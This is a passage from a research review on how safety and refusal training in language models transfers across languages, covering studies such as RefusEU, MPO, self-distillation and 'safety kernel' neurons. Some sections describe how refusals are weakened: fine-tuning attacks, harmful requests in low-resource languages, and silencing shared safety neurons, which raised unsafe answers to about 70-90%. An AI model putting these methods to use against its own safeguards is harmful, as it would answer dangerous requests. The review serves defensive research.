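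All these rates depend on an automatic judge. When Neuwinger and colleagues regraded 5,000 answers with two other judges, agreement about which answers were unsafe was only moderate, mainly because the original judge was stricter. By both new judges' ratings, the fully trained models still gave fewer unsafe answers than the untrained ones.

Every model in the study received the same multilingual safety data, so there is no English-only run to show how much better that data was than English data alone. The study also applied both remedies from the two-feature example at once: harmful requests in other languages and harmless English requests with alarming wording. Their separate effects therefore can't be determined from the results.

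Neuwinger and colleagues also started from the pretrained Apertus-8B, before its developers had turned it into an assistant. After SFT and DPO on the multilingual data, the model gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time and refused 7.7% of the harmless requests, close to the results from the finished assistant. The multilingual data was evidently effective without earlier safety training.

### Languages left out of the training

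The HarmBench part of MSafeTemp covers 16 languages that do not appear in the training part. Neuwinger and colleagues compared them with the 43 other non-English languages, using translated requests:

| Model | Languages in training: before → after (%) | Languages left out: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

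The gains were nearly as large in the languages left out. Many of these have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian, for instance, is very close to Croatian and Serbian, so what a model learns from Croatian requests should transfer easily to Bosnian ones. Basque and Georgian have no such relative, yet for Apertus the rates for both fell from 13.7% to below 2%. Hausa, which ended at 6.9%, and Zulu, at 9.7%, accounted for nearly all of the remaining difference for Apertus. Without them, the average for the languages left out would be about 1.4%.

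Including a language in the safety training did not always make answers in that language safer. Olmo was trained on Amharic, yet its rate of unsafe answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps Olmo originally wrote Amharic too poorly to give a harmful answer, and the training improved its fluency more than its safety, but the study doesn't test this.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, report similar transfer in Gemma 2 9B with a method that changes under 1% of the model's weights. For each of five languages (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali), they trained the model on all the other languages in the training data and tested it on the one left out. On average, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.66% to 0.66% on a multilingual version of AdvBench and from 10.10% to 3.87% on MultiJail. Bengali's rate on MultiJail fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, still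 the highest of the five.

The two-feature example predicts this kind of transfer when the training data has harmful requests in several languages. But in RefusEU, the effects of training on English alone also transferred to other languages, so transfer to new languages doesn't by itself show that multilingual data is necessary. To show that, researchers would have to compare English-only and multilingual training with equal amounts of data, testing both on the same languages left out of training.

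Test scores can also overstate how well safety training transfers between languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public 8B model trained on RefusEU and found an unsafe-answer rate of 0.0% on MultiJail. MultiJail includes Swahili, Javanese and Thai, which are not in RefusEU. The result could reflect excellent transfer from European languages, but a model that refused every request would get the same score.

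### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Published experiments that vary the English share of the safety data while keeping its total size fixed are hard to find. In the closest one, a small experiment reported in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base on 80,000 examples each. Both copies got the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, spread evenly over six languages. The other 20,000 examples were English safety data for one copy and additional ordinary multilingual instructions for the other.

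The researchers then gave both copies harmless requests that sound alarming, and used a judge model to compare how helpful the answers were. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, and between 39.5% and 43.8% of the time in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. They left out Korean because both copies wrote it too badly. So English safety data made the model less helpful on such requests mainly in English.

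The copy with safety training saw fewer examples in the other languages, which should have made it less helpful in them and biased the comparison against it. Since the judge could also declare a tie, a preference rate of about 42% isn't enough to tell whether users of these languages got less helpful answers.

Yoon and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the safety training barely took effect outside English. They found a similar pattern in the released Qwen3-32B, except that its figure for Chinese was 55.6%, close to the 57.4% for English. In their own experiment, the figure for Chinese was as low as for the other languages. They attribute the released model's higher Chinese figure to Chinese safety data in its training. That would be good evidence that the language of the safety data matters, but the data isn't public and the two models differ in size.

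Other released models don't follow the pattern. In Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, safety training seems to harm users of other languages more than English speakers. The paper's abstract presents this as the general rule, but the paper's only experiment with controlled training data suggests the opposite.

This experiment also seems to conflict with RefusEU, where English pairs greatly reduced unsafe answers in every language. But Yoon and colleagues measured helpfulness on harmless requests, while Krasnodębska and colleagues measured refusals of harmful ones. Both results would follow if English training taught a model to refuse clearly harmful requests in almost any language, but to be wary of alarming words only in English. Differences in the starting models could also explain the conflict, since Qwen3-8B-Base had not been through an earlier round of safety training as an assistant.

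A better test would split 2,889 pairs from RefusEU's own data evenly over twelve languages, about 240 pairs each, to make a multilingual set the same size as the English-only one. The opposite test would use 34,668 English pairs. These would have to include new requests, because repeating the same 2,889 pairs twelve times would match the number of updates but not the variety. If the larger English set brought the 70B model close to 0.77% unsafe answers in low-resource languages, the advantage of the balanced mixture would have come from its size. If the rate stayed near 9%, the advantage would have come from training on several languages.

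Either test would be more convincing with harmless requests in every language, several runs per mixture and a starting model with no earlier safety training. Counting refusals in the user's language separately from refusals in English would also show whether the small model had learned to refuse in Slovak or only in English.

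## How other kinds of fine-tuning carry over between languages

In the RefusEU experiments, training on English refusals made models much safer in other languages but left a gap, mainly for the larger model. Fine-tuning for other purposes follows a similar pattern. Training in English usually improves a model's behaviour in other languages too, and adding a few examples in those languages improves it further. The gains tend to be smallest in languages with little pretraining text.

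### Following instructions and solving problems

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, compared training sets of the same size for ordinary instructions, a comparison that is hard to find for safety training. They fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 everyday requests with good answers, and used Google Translate to produce the same examples in eleven more languages. A larger model then compared each copy's answers with those of a copy trained entirely in the test language, so a score of 50% means the two did equally well.

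English was the best single training language on average and Hindi the worst, but even the copy trained on Hindi scored over 30% in nine of the other eleven languages. The researchers then replaced about 40 of the English examples with three or four in each of the eleven other languages, which clearly improved the answers in those languages. In a second experiment that added only five languages, a similarly small share of non-English examples also improved answers in six languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

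Forty examples are too few to teach a model Finnish, so they must have changed how it used what it already knew. This resembles Warstadt and colleagues' finding that a few unambiguous examples can switch a model from a surface rule to a deeper one. If refusals work the same way, training on a few dozen harmful requests in other languages might close much of the gap.

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, point out that replacing English examples with examples in another language also reduces how much English the model gets. In 220 training runs on maths problems and calls to software tools, they kept all the English examples and added translations of them. Adding one language beat English-only training in 74% of comparisons on languages outside the training data, and in 75% of comparisons on English. In this design, each added language also increases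 the number of examples, which could explain some of the gain. But both designs show a benefit from a second language, so the benefit is probably real.

The typical gain in languages outside the training data was 1.6 percentage points for maths and 3.4 for tool calls. When the test language was the one added to the training data, the gains were 8.4 points for maths and 9.3 for tool calls.

Languages with little text benefit most from training data of their own. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, used reinforcement learning to train nine models on puzzles with checkable answers, in one of eleven languages at a time. Spanish scores rose by an average of 22.7 points after training on English puzzles and 27.5 after training on Spanish ones. Swahili scores rose by an average of 17.3 points with English puzzles and 32.2 with Swahili ones. Training on Swahili was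 also among the least effective ways to improve the other languages, much as training on Latvian was in RefusEU. Evidently, models can tie a skill partly to the language they learned it in, even when no safety data is involved.

### Suppressing toxic text

Training a model not to produce insults and obscenities also carries over from English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They then gave the models openings likely to lead to toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, in percent:

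| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Under 2% | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Under 2% | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23 8B | Under 2% | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The smaller models improved more, but the researchers also trained all of their weights, which is probably the reason.

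Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in mGPT. Each layer of such a model contains a block of neurons whose contributions add up:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j g(u_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation that enters the block and $u_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects. The function $g$ lets strong matches through and mostly blocks the rest. When the neuron fires, it adds $w_j$ to the model's activity, which makes certain tokens more likely.

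The researchers used English text to find 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, that fired on toxic openings and promoted toxic words. The same neurons fired in many other languages, and some promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down by hand, without any training, lowered the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also reduced their activity in every language. These results are good evidence that English training reduced toxicity in other languages by suppressing components the languages share.

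The effect was weaker in languages whose representations in mGPT were less similar to those of English. Toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model could better match to their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT was trained on less text in these languages than in the others. The study could not include low-resource languages because the tool that scored toxicity doesn't support them.

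*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that English-only training on hate-speech tasks improves how a model handles hate speech in other languages, but that the model still handles slurs poorly. Slurs are specific to each language, so a model can't learn the slurs of other languages from English examples.

### Scoring answers

The older method that DPO replaced scores answers with a separate model, called a reward model. Because a reward model outputs only a number, researchers can use it to test whether judgement carries over between languages without also testing how well a model writes.

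Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages and chat replies in three. They then used each reward model to improve a model that wrote in a different language. People preferred the improved model's answers to the original's in up to about 70% of cases. Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one from the same language.

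Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may come to favour particular words in its training language. Only a model that writes in the same language can learn to overuse those words. The evidence for this kind of overfitting to wording is weak, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text shared a language and 63% when they didn't.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested safety judgements specifically. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs, including some from safety datasets, and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. On safety questions in each of these four languages, the English-trained reward models picked the better answer more often than those trained in the test language,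 by 0.2 to 4.5 points across both base models. The comparison keeps the base model and the number of pairs fixed, but flaws in the translations may have made the other reward models less accurate.

However, reward models don't work equally well in every language. One established reward model that Hong and colleagues tested averaged 90% accuracy in English and 72% in Korean, and *mR3* (2025) still describes existing reward models as worse outside English.

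Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight models score the same requests and answers in 23 languages. The models usually ranked the better answer higher in every language, but they gave higher scores overall in languages with less text, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. One reward model ranked safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same cutoff score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

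When a reward model only compares answers to one request in one language, a general shift in its scores cancels out. That may be why the 2024 results looked so good. Refusing is more like applying a cutoff, so a shift can matter, as it did with the low harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

### Why refusal might carry over less well

A model can avoid toxic text without considering what the user wants, because it only has to keep certain ideas out of its writing. To follow an instruction, it has to understand the request but not judge it. Refusing well is harder, because the model must work out what someone could do with the answer. It must also overcome its general tendency to help, which instruction tuning has spread to other languages. Refusals can therefore be less reliable in those languages even when refusal training carries over well, if helpfulness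 carries over better.

The language of the reply also affects the measurements. Shaham's models consistently answered in the language of the request, but the smaller RefusEU model often refused in another language, which still counts as safe. Refusal can therefore appear to carry over better when measured by unsafe-answer rates than it would if replies also had to be in the right language.

In 2024, Li and colleagues contrasted the success of their English toxicity training in other languages with earlier findings that refusal carries over poorly. But some of those findings came from tests of finished products such as GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI had not published. RefusEU also makes the contrast look weaker, because training on English refusals removed 96% of the 8B model's unsafe answers, while English toxicity training lowered Llama 3 8B's rate of toxic output by only 69%.

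These two percentages don't show that refusal carries over better, either. The toxicity study used over eight times as many pairs but trained under 2% of the weights, and it counted a single bad continuation out of 25 as a failure. The RefusEU model had also already been through Meta's safety training. The comparisons within Shaham's and Hong's studies are sounder, because each used the same model, the same number of examples and translations of the same content. To learn whether refusal carries over worse than other behaviours, researchers would have to train both in one model with equal amounts of data.

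### The language of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Their safety training can include example traces, which developers could leave in English or translate. Al Sahili compared these options in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project for a course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. The training examples came from Wang, Tu and colleagues' *STAR-1*, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning.

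The experiment used one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that normally reasons in the user's language. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two tests, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi:

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English requests and traces | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English traces | 80.5 | 83.2 |
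| Translated requests and traces | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Most of the improvement came from translating the requests, which added 14.5 points on StrongREJECT. Translating the traces, which Al Sahili stresses, added another 2.1. A difference that small, in one small model graded by another model, could easily be noise. The article doesn't give the total number of examples in each version. If the translated versions combined all five languages, they had about five times as much data as the English one.

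Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, offer better evidence that the reasoning trace itself matters little. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, because such models often reason in English even when the request is in another language. For each harmful request in six languages other than English, they replaced the model's trace with the one it had written for the English version. The average unsafe-answer rate barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. The gap between languages therefore can't come mainly from worse reasoning about non-English requests.

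Sometimes the models reasoned safely but gave an unsafe answer. On one test, Qwen did this for 14% of the Nepali requests and none of the English ones. On the other test, only about a quarter of Qwen's unsafe Nepali answers followed safe reasoning, so this mismatch explains only some of the failures.

Perhaps the request largely determines the outcome before the reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that researchers can predict from the beginning of the trace whether a model will refuse, and that later deliberation has limited influence. This would explain why replacing the traces changed so little, and why translating the requests helped Al Sahili's model much more than translating the traces.

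Training a model to reason in a language other than English can also make it less capable. In *ReasonXL* (2026), SFT on translated traces lowered science scores by 4 to 11 points in one model and 25 to 34 in another, although reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the loss. Dobler and colleagues found a smaller drop when they rewarded models throughout training for reasoning in the language of the puzzle. Scores were on average 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model, than when they rewarded reasoning in English. Al Sahili reports only safety scores, so we can't tell from that experiment whether translated traces made the model worse at anything else.

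### When refusals weaken in several languages

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) reports that when fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals in one language, it can erode them in others too. A refusal mechanism partly shared between languages would explain both this result and why refusals learned from English training spread only partly to other languages, although the two findings seem to conflict.

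Refusing takes several steps, from recognizing the harm to starting a refusal, and English training may strengthen some of them only for English. But if all languages share a step, damaging it weakens refusals in every language. Suppose a model refuses requests that score 6 or higher for harmfulness, and that harmful requests score 10 in English and 7 in Thai. If fine-tuning in a third language lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses in English but not in Thai. Wang and colleagues' finding that one refusal direction affects many languages also suggests a shared step.

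However, models differ in how much they share between languages. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on harmless examples in nine languages. Llama 3.2 3B answered more harmful requests in English afterwards, whatever the training language, as expected if the languages share a mechanism. Gemma 3 4B generally answered fewer harmful requests in English after training in other languages, although training on Portuguese made it answer four times as many in Portuguese. The smallest Qwen model refused more after most of the fine-tuning runs, perhaps because its general quality had fallen.

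Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and in its training language, so their results don't show what happened in other languages. The contrast between building and eroding refusals may also be smaller than it looks, since English training in RefusEU removed most unsafe answers even in low-resource languages. Eroding refusals may be easier in any language, because a model trained to be helpful already tends to answer whatever it doesn't refuse.

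## Repairs that reuse the English behaviour, and what they show about the cause

If languages share part of a refusal mechanism, a small change might make refusals learned in English work in other languages too. Researchers have built several repairs on this idea, and the results also give evidence about the cause. If a model starts refusing in Swahili after a change too small to teach it Swahili, its Swahili must already have been good enough for it to refuse. This inference is weaker the more a repair adds, and repairs range from a few dozen labelled requests to new training in several languages.

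### Recalibration without retraining

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages score too low on the harmfulness direction to trigger a refusal. Their repair addresses this without changing the model's weights. They computed the direction separately for ten high-resource languages and trained a classifier on activations measured along these ten directions, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per language. For each low-resource language, they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and set the cutoff above which the classifier flags a request as harmful. While the model responds to a flagged request, the method adds the harmfulness direction at one layer. For all other requests, it removes the direction.

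The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, averaged over six low-resource languages. A model that refused everything would score zero.

| Model | Unchanged | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
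| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, and false refusals rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also adjust activations, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST was no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

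Qwen and Gemma improved even without examples in the target language. Llama got worse, probably because a cutoff suited to high-resource languages was too high for its weaker scores. The method would then have treated many harmful requests as harmless and removed what little signal they had. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked about as well on the others, so the examples didn't have to come from the language being repaired. Calibrating on a different low-resource language worked much less well in Llama.

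The repair hardly changed scores on Global MMLU, but those scores were between 23% and 35% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so the test could not have shown much loss of ability. After the repair, the models still failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests. Qwen's refusal rate in Amharic, for example, rose from 4% to only 32%.

### The model's stronger language as the teacher

Other repairs retrain the model, using its behaviour in a language where it refuses well as the target. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, began by measuring how strongly a model prefers a refusal $y_w$ to a harmful answer $y_l$ in each language. They call this the reward gap:

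$$G = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token of the refusal was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer, but in Swahili it was only 1.05 times as probable. The model answered 9% of these requests unsafely in English and 57% in Swahili.

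MPO trains the model to bring the other languages' gaps up to the English one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\, G_{\text{target}} - G_{\text{dominant}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big]$$

$G_{\text{target}}$ is the gap in the target language under the model in training, and $G_{\text{dominant}}$ is the gap for the same example in the dominant language under the original model. The factor $\beta$ is 1 or 1.5, depending on the model. With $\beta = 1$ and an English gap of 1.58, a Swahili gap of 0.05 adds $(0.05 - 1.58)^2$, or 2.34, to the loss, and a Swahili gap of 1 adds only 0.34. In the second term, $h$ is the activation at the last token of the dominant-language request, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is its original value. This term discourages changes to how the model processes English.

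The training data consisted of 100 English requests, each with a refusal the model wrote and a harmful answer from an existing dataset, plus machine translations into six languages. On MultiJail, Llama's average unsafe-answer rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 11.0% to 6.8%. DPO on the same 700 pairs reduced the rates to 14.7% for Llama and 10.6% for Gemma. These rates count irrelevant answers as unsafe. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and conversation changed little or improved.

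Llama's rate of unsafe answers depended heavily on the teacher language: 17.0% with Arabic, 44.5% with Swahili and 58.2% with Bengali. This makes sense, because matching a gap near zero trains a model to have almost no preference for refusing. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese worked better than English, with 30.3% unsafe answers against 35.6%. MPO evidently needs a teacher language in which the model already refuses well, but that language doesn't have to be English.

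The method is also sensitive to changes in its design. Removing the division by length raised Llama's rate to 45.1%, and replacing the second term with a more common penalty raised it to 42.1%. Both results are worse than no training. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to refuse, since the training method may have caused the failure.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, did without example answers. They used two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's prediction of each token towards the teacher's:

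$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the predictions of the student and the teacher, $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the request, $c$ is the instruction, and KL is the divergence used earlier to compare chat and base models. The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability, which concentrates training on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. The weights modestly lowered Llama 3 8B's unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail, from 3.3% to 2.0%.

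The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered these and six others. The table gives average unsafe-answer rates on MultiJail in percent, again counting invalid answers as unsafe. The last column gives results for the version in which the student writes the training answers.

| Model | Original model | Original model, also given the English version and instruction | After MPO | After self-distillation |
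|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 2.0 |

The results for the original models are the best evidence about the cause. Adding the English version and the instruction prevented most of the unsafe answers without changing any weights. The models could therefore already refuse these requests but often failed to when they saw only the translation. However, the result fits two explanations, because an English version would help a model whose refusals depend on English wording and also one that reads Bengali poorly.

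Self-distillation also worked in languages outside the training data. Llama 3's unsafe-answer rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Qwen3-8B's rate in Swahili was still 67.6%, but this includes invalid answers, which made up 61.0% of all its answers. Only 6.7% were harmful. In one example, the original Qwen3 misread a Swahili question about selling a daughter for sex as one about money for a wedding. After training, its English reasoning identified the request correctly, but its Swahili answer was unusable. Poor Swahili was clearly a large part of this model's problem.

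Llama 3 kept its score of 48.2% on a multilingual knowledge test, and its mathematics score rose slightly. But when Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English version and instruction, the knowledge score fell to 18.6%, and the unsafe-answer rate was 11.6%. Kim and Kim's experiments with reasons-only refusals also suggest that copying fixed refusals teaches a cruder rule. Stable knowledge and mathematics scores do not show that false refusals stayed rare.

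### Training only selected components

If languages share components that produce refusals, training only those components should improve safety in many languages at once. Miao and colleagues searched for neurons that contributed to refusing harmful requests but not to answering harmless ones. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing one changed the other, and called these linked neurons safety pathways. When they set the pathways shared with English to their average activity on harmless requests, Qwen3-8B's unsafe-answer rate on AdvBench in other languages rose from 32.5% to 91.7%. The same change to randomly chosen pathways had almost no effect.

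The repair trains only the weights in the English pathways, which are under 1% of the model. The training data consists of harmful requests paired with refusals in English and other languages. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail for this repair and for other training methods, including LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

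| What the researchers trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| All weights | 8.7 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| LoRA | 2.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| English safety pathways | 2.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Choosing the right components mattered most in Qwen. In Llama, training random pathways achieved about 85% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the refusals in the training data and didn't depend on which pathways were trained.

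One version of the experiment used only English data. In Gemma, this lowered the average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, while the multilingual data lowered it to 2.3%. In Qwen, the rate was 23.4% after training on English data and 8.3% after training on multilingual data. Qwen's starting rates in this comparison are 15.2% for MultiJail and 22.8% for AdvBench, which look swapped judging by the paper's other results. Whichever figure is right, English-only training failed to lower Qwen's MultiJail rate. The multilingual set contains the English examples plus translations, so part of its advantage may come from having more examples.

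False refusals on XSTest fell slightly in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama. But they rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen, which had the largest safety gain from choosing the pathways. XSTest is in English, and the paper doesn't mention a translated version, so we can infer little from these results about false refusals in Bengali or Swahili. Knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within about half a point of their original values in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen.

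*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave English no special role. For each of six languages, the researchers picked the 5,000 neurons whose activity rose most clearly for harmful requests, then kept those that appeared in all six lists. This "safety kernel" made up 0.12% of the neurons they examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B. Silencing it raised the unsafe-answer rate from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen and from 26.5% to 71.6% in Llama. Silencing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

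They also tried a repair without training. They recorded the kernel's average activity during English and Chinese refusals and added it while the model answered in other languages. Unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, but only from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama. Training worked better. They used LoRA to train on harmful requests with safe answers in several languages, changing only a chosen set of neurons. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail and the percentage score on MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems.

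| LoRA changes allowed in | Qwen3-8B: unsafe | Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.4 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| All neurons examined | 5.5 | 44.4 | 4.7 | 38.1 |
| English safety neurons | 8.3 | 45.0 | 6.8 | 43.9 |
| Safety kernel | 7.5 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 46.1 |

Ordinary LoRA was slightly safer but lost much more mathematical ability. Neurons chosen from English alone did nearly as well on safety as the kernel, as one would expect if the components that matter in English also matter in other languages. In five languages that Xie and colleagues had not used to find the kernel, unsafe answers fell from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama. They report no test of false refusals in the main text.

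It is hard to say which of these repairs works best. The papers on pathways and the safety kernel report the same figures for DPO and several other methods as the MPO paper, to the last digit, which suggests that the researchers reused them instead of rerunning the methods. Test conditions also differed. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B answered 40% of AdvBench's Bengali requests unsafely, while Xie and colleagues found that it did so for 73%.

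### What a working repair says about the original fault

The repairs that leave the weights unchanged are the best evidence that poor understanding isn't the whole explanation. A model can't learn Swahili or Khmer from 64 labelled requests and an added direction, yet these repairs made models refuse many more harmful requests and few additional harmless ones. The retrained models are weaker evidence, because training on translated requests may also have improved their ability to understand such requests. Poor language ability remains a likely cause where repairs mostly failed, as with Qwen in Amharic, or left unusable answers, as with Qwen in Swahili.

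Bad translation is also unlikely to explain most of the failures that repairs corrected. The repaired models refused the same translated requests that they had failed to refuse before, so those translations must have kept enough of the harmful meaning to be recognised. This argument requires a check on false refusals, since a model that refused more of everything would show the same improvement.

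The successful repairs fit better with a mechanism that languages share, but that responds too weakly in some of them, than with a rule that responds only to English words. Such a rule would leave nothing to amplify in a Swahili request. English data alone was sometimes enough to strengthen the shared mechanism, as in Gemma, but the classifier for Llama needed examples in the target language, and pathway training for Qwen3 needed multilingual data. MPO used translated pairs in every language it was meant to improve, while self-distillation needed only translated requests, and not in every language.

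These repairs don't prove that English-heavy safety data made the mechanism weak, because too little Swahili in pretraining could leave the same weak signal, and the same repair would correct it. The need for target-language examples doesn't identify the cause either, because the researcher would have to find the right correction for Swahili with either cause.

The studies also started from released models and didn't vary the safety training those models had already received. A more informative experiment would apply the classifier of Aziz and colleagues to two copies of one pretrained model, one trained on English-only safety data and the other on the same amount of multilingual safety data. If the English-only copy needed a much larger correction in Swahili, the language of the safety data would be responsible for the difference. If both needed about the same correction, pretraining would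 be the more likely cause.
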